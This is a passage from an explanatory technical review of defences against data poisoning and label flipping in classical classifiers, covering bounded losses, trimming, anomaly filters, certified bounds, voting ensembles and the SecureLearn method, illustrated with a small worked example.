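This scaling fails for a feature that is zero in more than three quarters of the points, as many word counts are, because its interquartile range is zero. It also leaves the outlier in the data, and the outlier can still shift a linear boundary.

Using more neighbours, larger leaves or shallower trees makes it easier to outvote an isolated wrong label, but the classifier also loses detail. A vote among 15 neighbours will usually overrule a genuine group of five unusual patients, just as it overrules five labelling errors.

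Stronger regularisation is less dependable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that retuning λ on trusted data reduced the effect of an attack. But Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, warn that more regularisation can make a model more vulnerable, because it becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. Under hinge loss, a point stops affecting a support vector machine's boundary once it is on the correct side and outside the margin, so a poisoned point that the model cannot fit continues to affect the boundary. In the ten-point example, no value of *C* protects the support vector machine from the far outlier.

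### Bounded losses and down-weighting

Ordinary logistic regression breaks down because the loss on a misclassified point has no upper limit. Bianco, Boente and Chebi (2019), in *Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, study a family of alternatives that minimise

$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\phi(y_i,z_i)+\text{penalty},
$$

where φ is a loss that levels off for badly misclassified points and *w* is a weight that shrinks for points with extreme features.

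The simplest bounded loss in the family is the squared difference between the label, coded as 0 or 1, and the predicted probability. For any one point, this loss can never exceed 1. With the far outlier added to the ten-point data, a steep curve centred on 6 has a total loss of about 1, all of it from the outlier, while a model that gives every point the same probability has a total loss of 2.7. The best fit therefore keeps its boundary at 6 and classifies all ten clean points correctly.

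That fit is harder to find than the ordinary one, because a bounded loss can have several local minima. This example has a second minimum at a slope of about 0.02, almost exactly where ordinary logistic regression ends up. An algorithm that starts from the ordinary fit will stay there and misclassify five of the ten points. Valdora and Agostinelli (2025), in *Robust Penalized Estimators for High–Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, call the starting point crucial for this reason and construct a robust one.

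Down-weighting handles extreme features by giving less weight to points far from a robust centre of the data. In the ten-point example with the outlier, the median is 7 and the median distance from it is 3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 for normally distributed data. The outlier lies 5.4 of these standard deviations from the median, and every genuine point lies within 1.4. A cutoff of 2.6 would give the outlier a weight of zero and leave the other weights unchanged. The distance ignores labels, so the flipped point at 9 would keep its full weight.

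A correctly labelled point at 31 would also lose its weight. According to Valdora and Agostinelli, discarding such good leverage points can make a fit less robust as well as less precise, because the bad points with ordinary features then have more of the influence. They tested their method on counts rather than classes, so their simulations do not show how large this effect is for a classifier.

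Bianco and colleagues ran simulations with 150 or 300 training points and 40, 80 or 120 features, only five of which mattered. They added 5% or 10% outliers and repeated each setting 500 times. When the outliers were widely scattered and misclassified, the squared error of ordinary logistic regression's probabilities at least tripled. The versions of logistic regression with both a bounded loss and weights had errors close to those on clean data. Mild outliers harmed these versions more than extreme ones did, because the weights did not distinguish mild outliers from clean points.

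On clean data, the effect of using a bounded loss depended on the penalty. With penalties that level off for large weights, the bounded and ordinary losses did about equally well. With the lasso, one of the bounded losses had at least twice the error of the ordinary loss. The lasso penalty keeps growing as the weights grow, so it can outweigh a bounded loss.

Choosing the penalty strength by ordinary cross-validation can undo a robust fit, because it adds up unbounded losses on held-out points, which may include outliers. Bianco and colleagues tuned a robust model this way on 300 points with 80 features and 5% outliers. The outliers' losses favoured a penalty so strong that the model found only 11% of the relevant features, and the error of its probabilities was 0.105. When cross-validation used a bounded, weighted loss instead, the model found all the relevant features and the error fell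 to 0.009. On clean data, the two procedures gave errors of 0.006 and 0.007.

### Trimming and medians

Trimmed likelihood keeps the ordinary logistic loss but adds up only the smallest losses. The algorithm fits a model, drops a fixed number of points with the largest losses, refits, and repeats until the set of dropped points stops changing. In the ten-point example with the far outlier, the ordinary logistic fit gives the outlier a loss of 0.85 and the clean point at 7 a loss of 0.80, so trimming one point removes the outlier, but only narrowly.

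The user must decide how many points to trim. Trimming too few leaves bad points in, and trimming too many removes genuine points near the boundary, which are often the most informative. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* similarly criticizes an earlier robust logistic regression for needing to know the share of outliers in advance. A wrong estimate harmed it considerably, especially when there was no attack.

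Models built from class means can use medians instead. Adding the far outlier moves class A's mean from 3 to 7.67 but its median only from 3 to 3.5. Class B's median remains 9, so the midpoint between the medians moves from 6 to 6.25, and a classifier that picks the closer median gets all ten clean points right. Moving the outlier to 1,000 doesn't change either median. The flipped point also puts the midpoint at 6.25.

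Naive Bayes also needs a robust estimate of spread. With the outlier present, replacing each standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the class median reduces class A's spread from 10.5 to 2.2. The model then predicts B between 6.7 and 20.1, instead of only between 6.3 and 11.8, and its probability of B at 11 rises from 71% to 99%.

Medians stop working when bad points make up half of a class. Adding five outliers at 31 to the five genuine members of A moves A's median to 18. Medians are also less precise than means on clean data. For a large sample from a normal distribution, a median needs 57% more points to be equally accurate.

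### What filters measure

A filter gives each training point a score for how unusual it is, removes the points above a threshold, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. A distance filter scores a point by its distance from the mean of its labelled class, and a neighbour filter by its distance to the *k*-th nearest training point. A density filter compares the density of the data around the point with the density around its neighbours. A loss filter uses the point's loss under a model trained on all the data.

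These are the scores in the ten-point example, with *k* = 5 and every filter fitted on the contaminated data. The density score is the point's fifth-neighbour distance divided by the average fifth-neighbour distance of its five neighbours.

| Filter | Far outlier | Highest genuine point | Flipped point | Highest genuine point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class mean | 23.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
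| Distance to fifth neighbour | 24 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Density | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Loss, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Loss, support vector machine | 0 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The neighbour and density filters miss the point with the flipped label because they ignore labels and its position is ordinary. They could detect it if they compared each point only with others that have the same label.

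The last row shows how poisoned data can make a filter remove the wrong points. The far outlier makes the support vector machine classify every input as A, so the outlier fits perfectly and the five genuine members of B have the largest losses. Removing the worst-fitting points would delete class B and keep the outlier. A distance filter with a fixed cutoff in standard deviations would also miss the outlier, as in the naive Bayes example.

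Fitting the filter on trusted data avoids this. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* tests a separate filter for each class, with the threshold set at a chosen percentile of the trusted points' scores. On Spambase, adding 20% poisoned points raised a linear classifier's error from 11.2% to 19.5%. A neighbour filter with its threshold at the 99th percentile held the error at 11.4% with and without the attack. On the digits 1 and 7, the same amount of poison raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%. A neighbour filter at the 90th percentile reduced that to 7.9% but raised the clean error to 4.4%.

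These results apply to an attacker who did not try to evade the filter, and the study found label flips much harder to detect than optimised points. The trusted set was also as large as the training set, with 200 emails in each for Spambase. Someone with 200 trusted emails could train on them alone and expect an error of about 11.2% without any filter. Filtering is useful when there is much more untrusted data than trusted data.

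### Bounds on the damage after filtering

A filter that stops known poisoning attacks may still fail against a new one. In 2017, though, many researchers expected filters to stop most poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, argued that poisoned points must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect, so defenders can treat them as outliers.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, addressed this by estimating the worst damage that any added points could do after filtering. Let *F* be the set of points that the filter lets through and κ the number of poisoned points per clean point. For a model trained to minimise a loss ℓ, the average loss on the *n* clean points *D* is at most

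$$
\min_\theta\left[\frac1n L(\theta;D)+\kappa\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right].
$$

The bound holds for the same reason as the limit proved by Suya and colleagues, but θ can be any model, not just the clean one. The second term assumes that every poisoned point is placed where it does the most damage to θ within the region the filter allows.

In the ten-point example, suppose a filter knows the true class means and removes points more than 4.1 units (2.6 standard deviations) from the mean of their labelled class. The worst point it lets through is at 7.1 labelled A, or its mirror image in B. A line with a slope of 1 and its boundary at 6 has no hinge loss on the clean points and a loss of 2.1 on that point. With one poisoned point per ten clean ones, the average clean loss after training is therefore at most 0.21 if there is no penalty on the slope. Each misclassified point has a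 hinge loss of at least 1, so the attacker can cause at most two errors on the ten clean points. Without the filter, a point at 31 raises the bound to 2.6, which is too high to rule out errors on all ten.

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to support vector machines, with filters that used the true class means. With 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, the bound on the test error was 7% for the digits 1 and 7, and 10% for images of dogs and fish. The attacks they found raised neither error above 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack, with only 3% poisoned data raising the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the large number of features, many of them irrelevant. The bounds assume that the training data represent the test data well and that filtering hardly changes the clean data.

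A real filter has to estimate the class means from the poisoned data. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error on both image datasets. With 30% poison, an attack that shifted the estimated means raised the error on the digit dataset to 40%.

Koh and colleagues tested five common filters against attackers who knew which defence they faced. Three were distance, neighbour and loss filters. The fourth measures distance only along the line between the class means, and the fifth measures how far a point departs from the main directions of variation in the data. Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear support vector machine's error from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The same filters had stopped every existing attack designed without them in mind. Such filters suit errors that arise independently, but an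 attacker can plan all the poisoned points together.

Researchers have since developed more filters, often for particular attacks. *Defending against beta poisoning attacks in machine learning models* (Gürsoy, 2025) proposes four defences against a single attack, including filters based on neighbour distance, neighbours' classes and clustering. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that poisoning can also evade defences in regression. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still calls anomaly detection a first line of defence, but recommends combining it with robust training and with filtering that accounts for how far the data can be trusted.

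### Separate parts and a majority vote

Voting ensembles trained on separate parts of the data, such as the 21 forests of Anisetti and colleagues, can guarantee some robustness to poisoning without detecting bad points. If a fixed rule assigns each point to a part regardless of its label and the other points, a flipped label or an added point affects only one classifier.

Each corrupted classifier can narrow the gap between the two leading classes by at most two votes, so the formula for the nearest-neighbour vote margin applies too. With 21 classifiers, a vote of 15 to 6 withstands any four flipped or added points, and a unanimous vote withstands ten. Altering a feature value counts as two corruptions if it moves the point from one part to another.

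The ten data points could form five pairs: 1 and 11, 2 and 10, 3 and 9, 4 and 8, and 5 and 7. A support vector machine trained on any of these pairs has its boundary at 6. If the far outlier joins one pair, the other four machines outvote the affected machine on every input. Pairing 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and so on instead gives boundaries at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The predicted class for an input at 6.5 then wins by only three votes to two, so the prediction has no guarantee against even one bad point.

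The guarantee covers only small numbers of bad points. If someone flips 100 of 1,000 labels at random, all 21 parts will probably contain flipped labels, and the formula gives no guarantee. The vote may still work well, as it did for Anisetti and colleagues. Using fewer parts reduces the loss on clean data, which was 1.7 to 4.8 points for their 21 forests, but also reduces the number of bad points that a vote can withstand.

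As with the nearest-neighbour guarantee, a scaling factor computed from all the data would let one outlier affect every vote at once.

### SecureLearn

Paracha proposed SecureLearn (2025), a defence that repairs labels as well as removing points. It first gives each training point the most common label among its seven nearest neighbours, if at least 40% of them share that label. Next it removes points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Finally, to make the model less sensitive to small changes, it adds copies of training points near the decision boundary, with features altered slightly according to their importance scores.

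The tests used Iris, MNIST and USPS, which contains 9,298 postal digits. They covered random flips, farthest-point flips and an attack that adds mislabelled copies of points from one class, each at rates of 10% to 20%. The table gives percentage recall under 20% farthest-point flips. The second figure in each cell is for the earlier neighbour-based relabelling method from *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*.

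| Model | Iris | MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.5, 91.7 | 84.2, 82.2 | 90.2, 81.5 |
| Decision tree | 88.9, 82.1 | 78.2, 78.1 | 81.0, 80.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.0, 77.8 | 57.2, 59.0 | 77.5, 77.3 |

SecureLearn does clearly better for the forest on USPS. Five of the other differences are two points or less, and the rest come from Iris, where the test set is small. Paracha also compared SecureLearn with a method for discarding points that lower accuracy, but that method's MNIST figures are identical to its Iris figures, so they are unusable.

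Results are weakest for naive Bayes on MNIST, where recall stays between 57% and 59% whatever the attack or flip rate. If relabelling had failed to repair the labels, recall should have fallen as the flips increased, so the model was probably almost as poor on clean digits. The reported detection rates do not show whether this explanation is right. For random flips on MNIST, they are 52% to 66% with the forest and 96% to 98% with naive Bayes, although the relabelling step does not use the classifier and should find the same flips in both cases.

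The thesis reports an accuracy of at least 90% in every case, which seems inconsistent with a recall of 57% on ten classes of similar size. Both figures can be correct if accuracy counts ten separate yes-or-no answers for each digit. A wrong prediction then makes two of the ten answers wrong, so a model that misclassifies 43% of the digits scores about 91%. For the same reason, the reported average drop of 3% in accuracy may understate the drop in the share of digits classified correctly.

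Relabelling can also make correct labels wrong. In the ten-point example with the flipped point, a vote of three neighbours restores the label at 9 but changes the label at 7 to A, because the neighbours of 7 include 5 and the mislabelled 9. A tree trained on the new labels misclassifies the clean point at 7 instead of the one at 9.

### Choosing a remedy for the suspected corruption

For far outliers, a tree or forest may need no further protection, and a nearest-neighbour method may need only robust scaling. A linear model needs a bounded loss with weights, or a neighbour filter fitted on trusted data. Someone should look at the points before discarding them, since a faulty sensor and a rare disease can both produce extreme values.

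Averaging reduces the effect of scattered label flips, whether through more neighbours, larger leaves, or forests trained on smaller samples. Relabelling can also help if the classes are well separated. With two classes and 20% of the labels in a region wrong at random, a majority vote of seven neighbours leaves about 3% wrong. Distance filters work poorly when the flipped points have ordinary features and the classes overlap.

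Relabelling can add errors when the flipped labels are clustered. Where 60% of the labels in a region are wrong, the same vote raises the share to about 71%. Using more neighbours or larger leaves also fails there because most of the nearby labels are wrong, so the user needs information from outside the suspect labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, checking 59 randomly chosen ones by hand gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. However, the sample should cover each class and each source separately, because a small cluster is easy to miss.

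When the data come from many contributors, it helps to use all of a contributor's points to train the same single member of a voting ensemble. One dishonest contributor can then corrupt only one vote, however many points they supply.
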